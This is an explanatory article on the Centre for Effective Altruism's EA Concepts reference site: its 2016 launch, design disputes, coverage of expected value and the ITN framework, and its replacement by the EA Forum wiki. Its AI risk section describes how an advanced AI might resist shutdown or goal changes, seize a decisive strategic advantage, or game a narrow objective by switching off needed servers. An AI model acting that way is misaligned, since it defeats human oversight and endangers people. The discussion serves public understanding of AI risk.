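# EA Concepts: the Centre for Effective Altruism's reference site and its replacement by the EA Forum wiki

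## What was EA Concepts, and whom was it for?

Effective Altruism Concepts, usually shortened to EA Concepts, was a website of short, linked articles on the ideas behind effective altruism. The research team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) launched it on 5 December 2016. CEA later let the site lapse and in 2021 moved much of its text into a wiki on the EA Forum. Many of the original articles are still online.

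Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, and acting on the answers. The movement's introductory page, *Find the best ways to help others*, describes EA as "an ongoing research project and a global movement". Its members compare problems as different as malaria, factory farming and the risk of human extinction, and ask where extra money or work would do the most good. Answering that question takes some knowledge of economics, moral philosophy and theories of how to decide under uncertainty, so newcomers soon meet a lot of unfamiliar vocabulary.

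The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity founded in Oxford that supports this community. According to its *What CEA is currently focusing on and why*, CEA began in 2011 as an umbrella for two groups: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. In July 2016, CEA's trustees put most of its loosely connected projects under a single management. Several research projects went into a new Special Projects Division, where a small team built EA Concepts.

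The EA Forum, the community's online discussion site, opened in 2014, according to its article *Effective Altruism Forum*. CEA runs it now but took it over only in 2017, so other people ran the site when the team announced EA Concepts there.

### The launch

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) dated its own copy of the launch announcement 5 December 2016, and the Forum post has the same date. Later references often put the launch in 2017, possibly because the site was first widely publicized that year. An early commenter thanked the team for opening the site at a rough stage and without promotion, and the *EA Newsletter* (2017) recommended it to 29,853 subscribers a month later, on 5 January 2017.

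Owen Cotton-Barratt, a part-time researcher at CEA, posted the announcement, *A new reference site*, on the team's behalf. Cotton-Barratt (2016) wrote that the community had learned a lot about how to help the world, but that the growth of this knowledge had created problems. Some important concepts had no easy reference. Newcomers could not tell what to read first or where to look up a given topic. It was also often hard to see how the different branches of research belonged to one intellectual project.

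The team made EA Concepts a hybrid, "somewhere between a reading list, an encyclopedia, and a textbook". They started with the best outside material they knew and wrote a guide to it. Like an encyclopedia, the site had short, separate articles for readers to dip into. Like a textbook, it had a conceptual map that related the ideas to one another and gave people a natural place to begin. These aims conflict somewhat, because someone citing a definition needs a short page that makes sense by itself, while a learner needs a reading order and a reason to continue. The first person to leave a long comment under the post raised much the same objection, and added that teaching is largely deciding what to leave out.

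The work took "the last month or two". In that time the team produced nearly 200 concept summaries with links to key resources, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Fundraising for 2017*. Stefan Schubert was the team's only full-time researcher until Max Dalton joined in late October 2016. Four others, including Cotton-Barratt, worked part-time, and the rest of the division helped. Two hundred summaries in two months is more than twenty a week, which partly explains why entries could be so brief. The team also deliberately prioritised having reasonable content across the whole field, so that the site would be useful from the outset.

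### How the site worked

Readers navigated the site mainly through the concept tree, an expandable outline that placed each entry under a broader one. Clicking the plus sign beside a heading opened the branch below it, and a number in brackets showed how many headings were directly underneath. Clicking the heading itself opened its entry on a separate page. To return to the tree, the reader had to scroll to the bottom of the entry and click a back button.

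An entry high in the tree might do little more than define a field and divide it. In the surviving copy of the site, *Ethical decision-making* defines its subject as the study of which actions we ought to perform, given what we know about the world and about what we should value. It then splits the subject into an idealized half and a practical half. The idealized half works like standard decision theory, which takes a set of actions, values and beliefs and ranks the actions. The practical half exists because people can find that theory difficult to apply. *Practical decision-making frameworks*, which is only a few sentences long, suggests choosing a broad problem first and then a method of working on it, and points to other entries for each step.

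Entries often ended with a list of further reading, and the choice of links could bias an entry. The day after the launch, a commenter pointed out that the entry on consuming animal products linked to three fairly specific points about eating animals, but neither made the case for vegetarianism or veganism nor linked to an article that did. A team member added a suitable link within five hours.

A harder correction concerned the entry on expected value, the average of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. The entry cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to support maximizing expected value. A commenter objected that the theorem proves less than that. It shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions must act as if maximizing the expectation of *some* measure of value, but it leaves the shape of that measure open. Suppose an agent values years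 of fulfilled life by their square root. Thirty years for certain then score about 5.5, while an even chance of 100 years or nothing scores only 5 (half of 10). The agent takes the thirty years, although the gamble offers fifty on average. This choice is risk-averse in the economist's sense but still meets the theorem's conditions.

The entry's author agreed. The entry had used "risk aversion" differently, to mean a dislike of risk as such, and the theorem does count against that. The author edited the text to separate the two meanings. The commenter replied that most of the entry still relied on the simpler notion of value, and the author edited it again.

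Readers could send specific suggestions and private comments through a feedback page, but they could not edit entries themselves, so every fix went through a member of staff. The way CEA built the site reflects this. CEA kept the text in Contentful, an online service for storing and editing web content. A program called Metalsmith fetched the text and turned it into a folder of finished web pages, which a hosting company, Netlify, served to readers. CEA recommends this arrangement in its technical documentation for any of its sites that consist mostly of fixed text, and the code for EA Concepts grew out of a shared template, CEA's *Contentful / Metalsmith Boilerplate*. Finished pages are easy to keep online, which probably helps explain why a copy stayed up after CEA lost interest in the project. But corrections would stay quick only as long as someone at CEA was reading the messages.

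### Intended users

In the announcement, the team left open who would use EA Concepts and said it hoped to find out. On 6 December a commenter asked for concrete cases and guessed at two: a newcomer who starts at the top of the tree and reads on, and someone in an online discussion who links to an entry to explain a term. Two days later a team member replied that both were close to what the team had in mind, but that for the first it had been thinking less of someone very new than of someone "somewhat engaged already", who might be familiar with some areas and want to learn about others.

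The team member's reply added people considering research or strategy work, a group the commenter had not guessed. They could use the tree to see how a line of research translates into better decisions, and so pick more important questions. They could also look for what was missing. The team member wrote that researchers tend to "explore out from existing streetlights", whereas a map of the whole space might show "big patches of darkness". Another commenter liked this idea and argued that the site could be useful even if all its readers already knew the content, because sorting it would expose weak points.

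A tree can show a gap only in relation to the headings its makers thought to include. The first person to comment at length approached this problem by arguing that a community started afresh in 2016 would include people from industry and government from the outset, along with researchers in technology policy, synthetic biology and machine learning, and would draw less heavily on philosophy and decision theory. The commenter wanted the more abstract decision theory moved to a glossary (the team agreed only that it should be less prominent) and wanted more about what people in the movement were doing. The site's short definitions were not much help to promising members of local groups who, the commenter wrote, often ask what they are supposed to do apart from attending meetings and reading canonical texts.

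Commenters in the thread also discussed who should write the entries. The person who had asked about users imagined a more comprehensive and speculative version for experienced members, part wiki and part discussion forum. The team had talked about something similar and put it aside as "could be cool, revisit later". Another participant thought that opening the site to more contributors would probably bring more content, faster updates, a wider range of views and some sense of community support. But it would probably also lead to duplicated and contradictory pages, damaging the structure that was a large part of what EA Concepts had to offer. Since the community already had a forum and a wiki, this commenter leaned towards CEA sticking to careful curation.

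### Reactions to the design

The sharpest criticism was about usability. Less than six hours after the announcement, the first person to comment at length listed several faults. Readers had to click before they saw any content, and they could neither search the site nor list its pages alphabetically. The plus signs were too small, and clicking on the words next to them should have had the same effect. The text was too pale and somewhat too small, and no summary appeared when the cursor was over a link. The commenter asked why the team had not used existing software such as Workflowy, an outlining program, and suggested working with Arbital, a platform for explanations built by three former Google employees, as another option. The same exchange later included a blunter doubt, that nobody would use the site "except for when people are linked to specific ideas".

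A second critic liked the idea but did not know where to go after opening the site, "so my instinct was just to wander away". This person asked for a "start here" section with beginner, intermediate and advanced levels, and for a concept map that was actually a map. The team had built the site partly to address the lack of an obvious starting point.

Other people disagreed. One, who claimed no expertise in design, found the tree, its numbers and its two kinds of link intuitive and easy to navigate. Another defended the plus signs and thought that making branches open when the cursor passed over them was a very bad idea. This commenter also saw some value in the numbers, and suggested that they count everything beneath a heading so that readers could judge how deeply the site covered a subject, but still wanted a search function and a better way back to the tree.

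The team accepted that the interface needed more work. A team member replied that much of the material had been in Workflowy during development and had been noticeably worse to use there. The team had expected people to explore the areas that interested them and get a rough idea of how those fitted with the rest, not to read the whole site.

These reactions come from a thread of 19 comments, nearly all posted in the first week, and several were the team's own replies. The thread is also weak evidence about how newer readers fared because, as one commenter observed, Forum users tended to be experienced members of the movement. That commenter suggested showing the top-level page to people new to EA and timing how long they took to lose interest.

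### The January 2017 consultation

In its fundraising document, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it was too early to assess the research team's output, but that it would probably judge projects meant to serve the community by web traffic and surveys of the people concerned. It put the chance of expanding EA Concepts in 2017 at 50% and the chance of starting a community research blog at 65%. It also expected the researchers to work more closely with the community staff on such projects, sometimes in a secondary role.

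On 18 January 2017 CEA posted in the Forum thread again. It was considering how much effort to put into expanding the site, and which features and content to focus on. It used an online form to ask for views from anyone, including people who had never used the site.

The request came at an awkward time, because narrowing the research projects was one of the Special Projects Division's top priorities for the year, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, January 2017* (2017), from the same month. The next supporters' letter, *CEA update, February 2017* (2017), announced the end of the division. A research team of two full-time and one part-time researchers remained, with Cotton-Barratt joining part-time to lead its direction. Its remit still included resources to help people engage more thoughtfully with effective altruism, so EA Concepts might have fit there. *CEA’s 2017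 review and 2018 plans* (2017), published that December, did not mention the site or give any figures for its use. It proposed a new series of articles on effectivealtruism.org, to serve as "a common reference work for the community".

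## How did the site arrange ideas and compare causes?

EA Concepts put its most general questions at the top of the tree and its practical advice lower down. Enough entries survive from the branch on ethical decision-making to follow this order from a theory of perfect choice to methods for deciding where to give money.

### From perfect choice to practical frameworks

The idealized half of the branch requires ranking every available action, which nobody can really do. According to the Effective Altruism Concepts entry at the top of the branch, a person could do a vast number of things at any moment, and the effects of each are hard to foresee.

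The Effective Altruism Concepts entry on practical ethical decision-making describes several difficulties. People forget about indirect effects and what others will do, and they struggle to weigh all their evidence. Even someone who has settled on a theory of what is valuable still needs a way to compare projects. Finally, decision theorists talk about actions, states and outcomes, while donors more naturally think about problems (such as malaria) and interventions, which are particular methods of solving a problem (such as handing out mosquito nets).

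The branch then leads to frameworks meant mainly for decisions about donations and careers. The Effective Altruism Concepts entry on these frameworks puts the choice of focus areas (the site's term for broad problems, which effective altruists usually call causes) before the choice of interventions. Another entry explains this order by saying that researchers can find the best charities more easily once they have narrowed the search.

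For the second step, Effective Altruism Concepts' *Cost-effectiveness analysis* describes a method that effective altruists took from economics, particularly health economics. An analyst compares an intervention's cost with its effect, measured in units such as years of healthy life or years of schooling. The analyst can do this on average or at the margin. Suppose a program has spent $1 million and added 10,000 years of healthy life. Each year cost $100 on average, but the next might cost $300 if the program has already reached the people who were easiest to help. A donor deciding whether to give more needs the marginal figure.

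Other surviving entries are closer to academic philosophy. *Moral theories*, for example, separates theories of value, about what is good, from theories of the right, about what people ought to do. Consequentialists accept a constraint such as "never kill" only if accepting it produces the most good in the long run. Deontologists and virtue ethicists hold that some actions are wrong even when they would lead to the best outcome. The entry leaves the matter open, since a commitment to doing the most good does not settle which constraints a person should observe.

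Effective Altruism Concepts' *Causal and evidential approaches* covers Newcomb's problem, using the example of a treasure hunter who finds two boxes in a cave. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a near-perfect predictor foresaw that the hunter would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw the hunter taking both. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change their contents. Evidential decision theorists recommend taking only the opaque box, because choosing it is good evidence that the money is there. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation gives an expected $990,000 for taking the opaque box alone and $11,000 for taking both.

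### The dispute over abstract theory

Material of this kind drew the main objection to the tree's contents. In the first long comment under Cotton-Barratt's announcement, the commenter proposed keeping a topic on the map only if research on it shaped what effective altruists did. Much of the section on idealized decision-making failed that test, so the commenter wanted it in a glossary. The rest would then be an organized account of why effective altruists found certain activities compelling, and readers would not have to ask why they should care.

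The team saw no need to cut anything, since people could skip what did not interest them, though it conceded that the idealized material was irrelevant for most users. It also wanted to keep the roughly logical order to help researchers looking for gaps. Another defence of the tree was that the material was already fairly unobtrusive and would be hard to play down further without losing its proper place in the structure. The critic still thought that boring or esoteric topics would lose the site its readers' trust and attention, and that the team could keep a logical layout while concentrating on the areas that mattered more.

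The two sides disagreed partly because they wanted the tree for different purposes. A researcher looking for gaps needs to see the obscure branches, while a newcomer who lands on one may well leave. A glossary would also have left the branch incomplete, because the site defined practical decision-making as whatever best approximates the idealized kind. The team could have addressed much of the complaint more simply by sending ordinary readers straight to the practical half.

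### The expected-value correction

Expected value is a piece of abstract theory that effective altruists use all the time. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Expected value theory* explains it with two drugs. The first gives an extra year of fulfilled life in 60% of cases, so its expected value is 0.6 years. The second gives two extra years in 40% of cases but takes away half a year in the other 60%, so its expected value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 years. If the drugs cost the same, funding the first will probably add more years over many patients.

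This argument assumes that the choice is repeated and that every year is equally valuable. A reader had accused the entry of misusing the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. That theorem also applies to single choices, but it does not require an agent to value lives or years equally.

An agent who values outcomes by the square root of the number of lives saved can consistently prefer saving 10 lives for certain (a score of 3.16) to a 50% chance of saving 22 (2.35), although the gamble saves 11 on average. But the same agent would have to prefer a 50% chance of saving more than 40 lives to the certain 10. Refusing a 50% chance of saving 50, which scores 3.54, would violate the theorem's conditions.

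Economists would call even the first refusal risk-averse. The site's author used the term only for the second kind, an aversion to risk that remains after the agent has put everything in terms of what they value. The reader found this explained in the companion entry on risk aversion but still thought the wording misleading, because someone who saw only the expected-value entry would probably assume the economic meaning. The reader called the subject "kind of a pet peeve" and offered to rewrite both entries.

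The author kept the job. After the first round of edits, the reader pointed out that the examples still counted years of life one for one, so the last paragraph, on the theorem, seemed out of place. The author made further changes but insisted that the site should cover both concepts.

The surviving entry seems to reflect these exchanges. It includes an explicit assumption that each additional life is equally valuable, and its final paragraph limits the theorem to risk neutrality in the "pure" sense. *Expected value*, the EA Forum's later article on the subject, has a similar caveat.

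The companion entry on Effective Altruism Concepts, *Risk aversion*, clearly separates the term's two meanings and cites the philosopher Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* as a defence of pure risk aversion. The reader had been puzzled by the phrase "unless some version of pure risk-aversion is true". The entry that appears to have replaced *Risk aversion* says Buchak advocates a theory that is "risk neutral in the pure sense", which is the opposite of Buchak's position.

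The distinction affects the advice given to altruists. The entry argues for being close to risk-neutral in the economic sense because extra altruistic effort loses value much more slowly than extra personal income does. A second $50,000 of salary usually improves someone's life less than the first, but a second shipment of mosquito nets may protect nearly as many children as the first. The entry lists some surprising conclusions: altruists might prefer risky careers, take unusual financial risks to increase an expected donation, or give to only one charity, although it notes considerations against the last. These conclusions depend on both the theorem and the claim about slowly diminishing returns.

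### Comparing focus areas with ITN

The expected value of working on a whole focus area is much harder to estimate than that of funding a drug, so for focus areas the site offered the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework. According to the EA Forum's article *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 while working on GiveWell Labs, a research project at the charity evaluator GiveWell. The project later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

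According to the Effective Altruism Concepts entry on the framework, an area is more promising the more important, tractable and neglected it is. Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved all the problems in the area, and tractability is how solvable those problems are.

According to the entry, an area that scores higher than another on all three questions is more promising, but the informal framework cannot rank two areas if each scores higher on at least one question. This rules out many of the comparisons people most want to make, such as one between an enormous problem that thousands of people already work on and a smaller problem that almost everyone ignores. The entry does not cover ties, though an area that was better on two questions and equal on the third would presumably still rank higher.

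The entry also warns about misuse, citing two articles from 2016. In *The important/neglected/tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, Robert Wiblin (2016) pointed out that the three questions overlap, so one fact can be counted three times. A neglected problem scores well on neglectedness, but it may also score well on importance, because neglect has left it serious, and on tractability, because nobody has tried the most promising approaches yet. Wiblin proposed holding the other factors fixed when judging each one, for instance by asking how important or tractable a problem would be if nobody were working on it.

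Wiblin also warned, as the entry does not, that the right measure of importance can change. When GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people, was testing its approach, the relevant measure was the one to two billion people who might eventually benefit if the idea spread. He thought that once most people in development knew the arguments for cash transfers, it made more sense to ask how poor each recipient was. Despite these problems, he favoured keeping the framework, partly because a major error in one part of the research does less damage when several criteria count.

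The second article, *Evaluation frameworks* (Michael Dickens, 2016), went further, arguing that the three factors are only a proxy for what donors care about, which is the good their own contribution will do. The proxy is useful for a first look at a focus area, but people mostly fund interventions. Dickens recommended estimating an intervention's effect directly where possible, then adjusting for the strength of the evidence. When choosing where to donate the year before, he had compared strong interventions from different causes.

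The EA Concepts entry cites Dickens for the narrower complaint that people wrongly use ITN to select interventions. His argument also raises a problem for the site's two-step order. A commenter under his article noted that a mediocre focus area can contain one excellent, overlooked intervention. A donor who rejects the area at the first step will miss it.

### Putting numbers on the three factors

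80,000 Hours, the careers organization, tried to solve the ranking problem by multiplying the factors. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection* describes this version but repeats the informal questions without units, so a reader could not multiply the factors from the entry alone.

The definitions are in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which uses the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The Forum's article credits this quantitative version to Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in late 2014, two years before announcing EA Concepts. It has the form:

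(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Two invented areas show how this works, with shares written as decimals:

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Units of good from solving the whole problem | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling resources | 0.1 | 0.1 |
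| Proportional increase in resources from one extra dollar | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |
| Units of good per extra dollar | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Area A is ten times as important as area B, and the two are equally tractable. But people already spend $100,000 on A and only $5,000 on B, so an extra dollar increases B's funding by a much larger proportion. By this calculation, the dollar does twice as much good in B, whereas the informal framework cannot rank the two areas. The calculation assumes that one dollar achieves a proportional share of what doubling an area's funding would achieve. If returns diminish, the next dollar does somewhat better than that, but the ranking stays the same as long as returns diminish in the same way in both areas.

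In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. Area A leads by 2 points on scale and B by 2.6 on neglectedness, so B should finish 0.6 points ahead. But the scoring table in *A framework for comparing global problems* gives the same top neglectedness score to any problem with annual spending of $100,000 or less, so A and B would tie on that factor and A would win on scale. 80,000 Hours is also reluctant to treat any problem as extremely neglected, and assumes that at least $1 million is going towards it unless a thorough search suggests otherwise.

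How pressing a problem looks also depends on how it is defined. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of global health to work on. Someone could therefore define a problem to get the answer they wanted. The EA Concepts entry repeats 80,000 Hours' advice to interpret the results cautiously. Dickens joked that 80,000 Hours told readers to be so cautious about its rankings that there was no point in making them.

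The surviving EA Concepts entry probably describes an early form of the method, because its newest sources are from 2016. On 13 February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) announced in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* that it had replaced its qualitative scoring of solvability with the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources would solve.

Clearer definitions also made precise criticism easier. In *Against neglectedness*, Forum user Arepo (2017) praised 80,000 Hours' new format for making it easier to see where they disagreed, and argued that the organization gave neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours values neglectedness because it expects people to take the best opportunities first, leaving less for those who come later. That reason doesn't apply where returns are constant or increasing.

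### Did the site rely too much on ITN?

In October 2019 another critic on the EA Forum complained that effective altruist writing could give the impression that ITN was the only way to compare causes, or the best one. The critic cited EA Concepts as the first example, saying that its two entries on cause prioritization presented ITN as the only or leading method. For decisions with a lot at stake, the critic wanted detailed estimates of what extra money would achieve.

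The surviving entries do not support the word "only". The ITN entry calls the framework informal and explains when it cannot produce a ranking, and both items in its reading list are warnings. The entry on recommended focus areas does not name ITN. It attributes most recommendations to "some form of framework" combined with moral or empirical assumptions, and distinguishes recommendations that rest on one set of assumptions from those that show what follows from several sets. An organization taking the second approach might recommend one focus area to donors who give animals' suffering great weight and another to donors who do not, without judging which view is right.

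The site even had an entry on a rival method, *A Bayesian model for focus area selection*. It describes a model by Dickens that starts with a prior expectation of how cost-effective interventions are and updates it with estimates for particular ones, to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. Dickens concluded that forms of vegan advocacy had the largest direct effects and the largest effects on the long-term future. The surviving copy is a late version of the site, so the critic may have read different text, but every source in this entry is from 2015 or 2016.

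The word "leading" is easier to defend. The entry on Dickens's model gives his conclusion but hardly explains how the model works, whereas two entries explain the ITN questions and how to use the answers. The site covered cost-effectiveness, which the critic cared about most, but classed it as a way of selecting interventions. Anyone following the branch in order would have chosen a focus area before reaching cost-effectiveness.

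## What did it say about existential risk and AI?

EA Concepts treated risk from AI as one example of existential risk, and existential risk as one kind of global catastrophic risk. The AI entry is very short, and the definitions and the moral argument appear in the entries on the two broader categories.

### Global catastrophes and existential risks

The Effective Altruism Concepts entry on global catastrophic risk defines it as a risk that could do serious harm worldwide. It cites a 2008 book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who deliberately left the lower limit vague but considered 10,000 deaths too few and 10 million enough.

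The Effective Altruism Concepts entry defines existential risk as the risk of an event or process that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Such a loss would also be a serious global harm, so every existential risk is a global catastrophic risk. But not every global catastrophic risk is existential, because people can recover from a global catastrophe. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be existential only if it permanently curtailed humanity's potential.

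Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, but the entry also gives two examples in which people would survive. A brutal totalitarian regime might never end, or a disaster might undermine industrial civilization and leave a much smaller population unable to rebuild its technology. Forum user MichaelA (2020) noted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* that whether such outcomes count as existential depends partly on values, because moral theories differ about what would fulfil humanity's potential. Someone who thought a small farming society could be as good as an industrial one might not call such a collapse existential.

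CEA's writers gave no probabilities for any of this, writing only that experts were uncertain. They explained why some philosophers think even small risks matter a great deal. Many people see no intrinsic moral difference between a life today and a life in a hundred years, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. If a trillion people could still be born, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth a million lives in expectation.

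The entry then gives two objections to this argument. One is that people have a special responsibility to those already alive, but not to those not yet born. Anyone who accepts this would give the trillion future people less weight, or none. The other is that existential risks matter in principle, but are so unlikely and so poorly understood that other work is more cost-effective. In my invented example, this objection applies to the one-in-a-million figure, since nobody can easily tell whether a project has changed the odds by that much.

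The entry on global catastrophic risks lists climate change as a non-existential risk, but notes that its indirect effects might be worse than its direct ones. Climate change might increase political tensions and so hasten nuclear or biological war. The entry also says that some people expect civilization to recover from most disasters. It supports their view with the examples of the Black Death and the Plague of Justinian, which each killed roughly 15% of the world's population without obviously derailing humanity's long-term prospects.

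Two old plagues are limited evidence about modern disasters. The entry recommends a 2015 post by Nick Beckstead, now hosted by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is partly about disruptions "far outside the range of historical experience". Beckstead argued that work on catastrophes short of extinction is worthwhile even for people who care overwhelmingly about the long-run future. The entry adds a simpler reason: the nearer-term harm from these catastrophes might be enough to make them a high priority.

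### The argument about AI

The Effective Altruism Concepts entry on AI makes its case in fewer than 200 words. It begins by saying that AI might help people flourish in ways nobody has yet imagined, and might provide tools for dealing with other risks. It then says that AI systems sometimes surprise people. It gives no examples for any of these claims, but it illustrates the claim that existing systems were mostly narrow with playing Go and minimizing a server facility's power consumption. Both were in the news in 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind reported cutting the energy Google used to cool its data centres.

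The rest of the argument is conditional. If people built a machine good enough at general reasoning, they might find it hard to interfere with how it worked. If the machine then behaved in ways that did not reflect human values, it might endanger humanity. It might use its superior intellect to gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. If its behaviour was also incompatible with human well-being, it could pose an existential risk.

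The entry asserts these steps without arguing for them. For instance, it does not explain why a good reasoner would be hard to interfere with. Bostrom's usual explanation is that a system can rarely achieve its goal after someone has switched it off or changed the goal, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent both. The entry also does not explain how intelligence would lead to power. A brilliant reasoner would need some way to affect the world, such as money, machines or people willing to do what it asked.

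The entry ends by noting that none of this requires the machine to be conscious or hostile to humanity. Readers can check this against the earlier steps, which concern only what the machine can do and how it behaves.

The outcome depends on several uncertain conditions all holding, including that people build such a machine, that it gains a decisive advantage, and that its behaviour is incompatible with human well-being. Someone who thought each of these three was 50% likely, given the ones before it, would put the overall risk at 12.5%. At 10% each, the risk would be 0.1%. The entry gives no basis for choosing between such figures.

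General-purpose models have since made the description of AI as mostly narrow out of date. Aguirre (2023) wrote in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay revised in March 2025, that new systems were beginning to match and exceed people across many cognitive domains. Qureshi (2026) opens *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an introduction to the subject for 80,000 Hours, by describing a change as large as the one from hunter-gatherer life to cities of millions.

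This makes the entry look dated but does not weaken its argument, which was always about general systems. In their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, Burden and colleagues (2023) likewise expected the most serious risks to come from future systems more capable and general than those of the day.

### What the entry left out

The entry gives no dates for these developments. It also barely explains how a machine would come to behave badly, beyond the phrase "for some reason". Its own server example could have filled this gap, since a program rewarded only for reducing power consumption might switch off servers that people needed while doing exactly what its designers had asked.

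The entry also leaves out deliberate misuse, in which a government or group does harm with an AI that obeys them. It covers only the danger from a machine that people cannot control. This is surprising because the site's own definition of existential risk includes permanent totalitarianism, and a government with powerful, obedient AI might find it much easier to stay in power.

The AI entry did not cover laws, international agreements or what AI companies should do, and it mentioned research only in the reading list. It also included no objections to the argument. The existential risk entry had two objections that also apply to AI, but someone who followed a link straight to the AI entry would not see them. A summary this short had to omit a lot, but a sentence on misuse and another on objections would have added little to its length.

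### The four readings

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the only book on the list and is annotated as a detailed analysis of the risks. Daniel Dewey's *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem* (October 2015) is an overview with suggested reading. Holden Karnofsky explained in a May 2016 essay why Open Philanthropy considered AI risk worth exploring. The last item, by Victoria Krakovna, is a list of readings on AI safety.

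The selection suggests a young field without a standard introduction. Two of the four items mostly direct people to other material, and a third is a funder's account of its own priorities. The dates also suggest that the field was young when EA Concepts opened in 2016. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2014 as the year of Bostrom's book and of a shift in effort towards technical research, and 2015 as the year of OpenAI's founding, an open letter on AI and a conference in Puerto Rico.

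The list includes no critics. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also recommends *Superintelligence*, but adds that the organization does not endorse all of the book's arguments, and suggests reading some of the responses. It describes the book as mainly about one kind of accident. Readers of EA Concepts would have learned from a similar note that the entry, too, covered only part of the subject.

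Later introductions covered the missing topics in more detail. In July 2022, Forum user Lizka (2022) compiled a reading sequence called *Intro to AI risk*. After a general profile of the problem, it has an article by Karnofsky on when advanced AI might arrive, then one by Ajeya Cotra on why AI built with modern deep learning might be hard to align with human intentions.

### The Forum's articles on AI

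The AI entry kept almost the same wording when CEA moved material to the EA Forum's wiki. The 8 January 2022 version of the wiki's *AI risk* entry still includes the Go program and the server facility. Editors added an opening definition and two readings from 2019, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* and an attempt by Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo to list all the significant sources of AI risk. They left out Krakovna's list.

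By May 2024, the same web address led to the EA Forum's article on AI safety, which contains none of the old text. The wiki has a separate article on AI alignment.

| Article | Last edit | Main text | Definition | Readings | Text from EA Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Altruism Concepts, AI entry | Undated; newest reading 2016 | About 185 words | None | 4 | – |
| EA Forum, *AI risk* | 8 January 2022 | About 200 words | Catastrophic or existential risk from creating advanced AI | 5 | Nearly all |
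| EA Forum, *AI safety* | 7 August 2024 | About 215 words | Study of how to reduce risks from AI | 11 | None |
| EA Forum, *AI alignment* | 22 July 2022 | About 40 words | Research on aligning AI with human or moral goals | 2 | None |

The EA Forum's *AI safety* article covers several things that the old entry did not. It divides the work into technical alignment, governance and forecasting. Its examples of governance include coordinating regulation across countries and giving companies incentives to be more cautious. Its main readings on the risk date from 2022 and 2023. Krakovna's list, which editors had cut from the earlier article, is the only one of the original four readings that it includes.

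The newer article also answers the objection that worrying about AI is a case of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger promises such an enormous reward for your wallet that even a tiny chance that the promise is true seems to justify handing it over. The article cites a survey of about 700 machine learning researchers. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and 48% put it at 10% or more. The article says these figures are at least five orders of magnitude too high to count as Pascal's mugging, which implies that only probabilities below about one in two million would count.

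If the researchers' guesses are at all reliable, the survey is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the total risk is tiny, but a weaker one to a donor who worries that their own contribution is very unlikely to make a difference.

The old entry explained in its own words how AI might become an existential risk, whereas the current article leaves the explanation entirely to its reading list. A newcomer with five minutes would learn more about the argument from the 2016 text, despite its gaps.

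The EA Forum's *AI alignment* developed from a description of which posts belonged under that tag, not from EA Concepts. Its main text contains only a definition and a sentence about 80,000 Hours ranking the problem among its highest priorities. The Forum covers the objections missing from the old entry in a separate article, *AI risk skepticism*, last edited in February 2024. Its readings include David Thorstad's series on exaggerated claims about AI risk.

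More of the old wording survives in the two broader articles. The EA Forum's *Existential risk*, last edited in April 2023, keeps both objections nearly verbatim, although its definition now refers to life's potential instead of humanity's. The Forum's *Global catastrophic risk* still has much of the passage on direct and indirect effects. Editors removed the mention of the Plague of Justinian and, citing a 2017 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, lowered the figure for the Black Death's toll from 15% of the world's population to 10%.

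## Why was EA Concepts dropped, and what replaced it?

CEA gave its clearest explanation for dropping EA Concepts on 2 March 2021, more than four years after the site's launch. In *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, Aaron Gertler (2021), a CEA employee who worked on the EA Forum, announced that the Forum's system of tags would become a full wiki. He described EA Concepts as a "proto-wiki with well-written articles" that CEA had deprioritized at some point and never picked up again, mainly because writing a near-complete list of the movement's important ideas and keeping it current was so much work.

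This fits the events of early 2017, when CEA asked readers how far to expand the site and soon afterwards broke up the division that had built it. But Gertler did not say who made the decision or when. Someone also kept updating the site at least occasionally, since it had entries on charity recommendations from 2017 and its surviving entry on moral uncertainty cites a book from 2020.

The first version was quick to write, but readers could not edit the entries, so completing the site and keeping it current would have needed staff indefinitely.

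### Earlier wikis

Letting readers edit had not worked well either. The commenter on Cotton-Barratt's 2016 announcement who favoured curation over open contribution had pointed to an existing community wiki, probably the one Eric Bruylant (2015) introduced in *Announcing the new EA Wiki*. Bruylant's wiki replaced an older site on Wikia, a free wiki host that showed advertisements, and was meant to summarize every important topic, cause and organization in effective altruism. A later commenter on Bruylant's post reported a broken link and asked whether the wiki still existed.

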